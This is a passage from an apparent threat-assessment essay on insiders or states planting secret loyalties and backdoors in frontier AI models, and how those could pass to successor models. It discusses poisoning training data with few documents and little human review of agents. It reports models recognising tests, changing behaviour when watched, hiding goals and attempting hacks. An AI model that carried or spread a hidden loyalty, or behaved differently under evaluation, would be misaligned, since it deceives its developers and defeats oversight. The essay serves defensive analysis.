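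| Remote intrusion | Moderate to very high | High for theft, lower for tampering | No recruit to confess, but intruders leave logs | Depends on whether they steal or tamper |
| Poisoned web pages | Very low | Very low | Anyone can read the pages, though the author may stay hidden | Unknown; later crawls may collect the pages again |

The table's entries are judgements, some supported by the prices and the eight-month figure. They favour theft over tampering most clearly for a country like China, which has the companies and engineers to use what it steals. North Korea could do less with a stolen training method, though it might sell it. A state like North Korea would not need its own AI industry to tamper with an American model, so the balance between theft and tampering might be closer there.

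A state could also combine tampering and theft. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at frontier labs worry that someone could poison a model so that it later copies research secrets to a less secure place.

### What "moderately likely" means

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity and rate insiders "moderately likely" to do so. They reason that the threat of prosecution deters insiders, but that access and inside knowledge help those who try. They give no probability or time period for either rating. The state and insider categories overlap, because an employee working for a foreign state belongs in both. Terrorist groups get the same "moderately likely" rating as insiders, with a lower chance of success than a state. The insider rating is a reason to prepare for tampering, but it doesn't establish whether tampering is more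 or less likely than theft.

Banerjee and Aarne do not count criminals among their main suspects, because stealing weights or running ransomware pays better. They considered a scheme in which someone slants a model that hedge funds use towards certain shares and buys those shares before the funds do. They concluded that the effect on real trades would be too hard to predict to justify the effort.

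They also thought states were unlikely to sabotage models until AI became central to weapons or the US and China entered an urgent race. The first condition is now closer to being met, because armed forces use frontier models to help with targeting.

RAND's experts rated the feasibility of many attack methods from 1 to 5, but only as ways to steal weights. Their views on recruitment and similar methods varied widely. No comparable ratings exist for tampering.

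*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the threat serious partly because researchers have already planted loyalties in openly available models, and these loyalties went undetected by tests of the models' answers. The experiments are good evidence that tampering is possible, but they don't help much in estimating how many people will try it.

### How much the lack of cases proves

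There is no public case of a state using an insider to alter an AI model. Suppose someone begins with a 10% estimate that it has happened. If such tampering would have become public 90% of the time, the lack of a case should cut the estimate to about 1%. If it would have become public only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

The lower detection rate seems more realistic. Auditors often miss narrow loyalties even in experiments, and a lab that found one might not disclose it. RAND reports that most advanced hacking operations go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

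Banerjee similarly argues that outsiders are least likely to hear about sabotage when it succeeds. Banerjee's two examples are Stuxnet, which showed operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges, and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped get Stuxnet into the Iranian plant. If so, one of the best-known cases of state sabotage also relied on someone with access. States will evidently tamper with a rival's technology when they think the stakes are high enough, though both targets were nuclear programmes.

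Poor detection also hides thefts, so it gives no reason to think that tampering is the more common of the two.

### Could one person plant something that lasts?

One employee could probably plant a narrow backdoor that survives until release. In experiments, a few hundred documents or fewer were enough to plant one, and some planted behaviours survived post-training on clean data. The evidence comes from models much smaller than a frontier lab's, so applying it to current models is partly a matter of judgement.

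A lasting backdoor may still be of little use. Banerjee thinks that before release, testers could well notice a backdoor that affected every American codebase. One that responds only to an obscure name in the code would be easier to hide, but it would affect only software containing that name. A state might therefore already need some access to each target, which might give it simpler ways to do damage.

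A broad loyalty would be more useful, but it is harder to plant accurately. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. An insider who wanted a slight lean towards one government might similarly end up with a model that praises authoritarian rule in general, which evaluators would be more likely to notice. The narrow loyalties researchers have built so far have mostly stayed within their intended limits. Nobody has publicly shown that a broad one can survive a frontier lab's full training, which continues after release.

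The limits of current models are now a weaker reason to doubt that one could serve a foreign state for long without supervision. Banerjee and Aarne thought in early 2026 that models lacked the awareness and agency for a sophisticated loyalty, but that judgement is already out of date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise tests, change their behaviour during them and hide goals their developers did not intend. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish normal production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents have also tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

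The sceptical case is therefore out of date on what models can do, but it is still strong on reliability. An intelligence service that plants a loyalty in a model can't be confident that the loyalty will last or that the model will act on it at the right time, whereas theft avoids both problems.

### Passing a loyalty to later models

A state that altered one model would normally have to repeat the work for each replacement. If every attempt carried a 10% risk of exposure, the risk of being exposed at least once in six attempts would be 47%. If the model could plant the same loyalty in its successor, the insider would not have to keep taking this risk, and the loyalty might last long after the insider had left.

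To pass its loyalty on, the loyal model would need to work on its successor's training, make a change that taught the same loyalty, and get that change past the lab's reviews. The successor would then have to do the same with the next model.

AI models already have much of the access needed for tampering. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents generate and filter pre-training data and supply the scores that guide post-training. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February.

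People review little of this work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. Most of that activity is unrelated to training a successor, and reviewers may check training changes in other ways. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

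These figures show that a loyal model would have opportunities, but not that it could use them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a model could pass on misalignment or a backdoor by poisoning training data or the models that score answers, but they don't report a frontier model doing so. In the experiments on subliminal learning, models passed on simple traits, often weakly and only under certain conditions. Nobody has measured how often a model would succeed in passing on its loyalty, but even if each did so 80% of the time, the chance of the loyalty lasting through five successors would be only about 33%.

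Frontier companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This forecast gives a state a reason to wait before planting a loyalty in a model, because one planted too early might disappear with the next model. The lack of known attempts so far could mean that states aren't interested, or that they are waiting until a change would last. The forecast also gives labs a reason to secure their training records before they remove people from the process.

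### Do defenders have the advantage?

Some researchers argue that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, partly because testers can check for loyalty to each likely principal in turn. A narrow trigger makes this checking much slower.

A state is unlikely to have corrupted Claude, Gemini and GPT in the same way, so a government could also have each model check the others' work. This should help most with software, where a reviewing model can point to a specific flaw, and less with policy advice, on which uncorrupted models may disagree. If one company's model were far ahead, the others might not be capable enough to check its work.

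Catching an insider may prevent further attempts by that person, since the lab can dismiss them and warn other companies. The lab can also retrain the model from clean data. But if a foreign intelligence service recruited the insider, it can recruit someone else, and it may have learned from the failure. Accidental misalignment has no culprit to remove, so it may return in the next training run.

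Labs could also monitor what employees ask AI agents to do, since anyone who needs an agent's help to corrupt a model has to describe the task. But safety researchers build corrupted models to test defences, so many alarming requests would be legitimate.

Banerjee suggests running a finished model on its entire training dataset and looking for bad behaviour, which could reveal a backdoor and its trigger. Processing text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the check would add roughly $170 million to the cost of a $500 million pre-training run. Checking only the fine-tuning data would be far cheaper. The lab would need a complete and trustworthy copy of the data, and the check could miss a trigger that never appears in the data.

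These are mostly arguments rather than test results, and several depend on records or monitoring that a lab may not have. They also compare planted loyalties with accidental misalignment, so they don't show that tampering is easier to stop than theft.

### Executives have different incentives

An executive has little reason to steal a model the company already owns, so tampering is the more plausible threat from executives. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research group's April 2025 report, lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but not foreign agents, as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power.

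Forethought treats secret loyalties as one of three dangers, along with an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders and exclusive access to the most powerful systems for a few people. An executive who already had such a workforce or such access might not need to hide a loyalty in a model.

The concern about executives is based on their authority and access, not on any count of attempts. An executive may lack the skill to alter a model alone, and any employee asked to do it could refuse or report the request. AI agents could remove the need for staff if they followed the executive's instructions and nobody else reviewed what they did.
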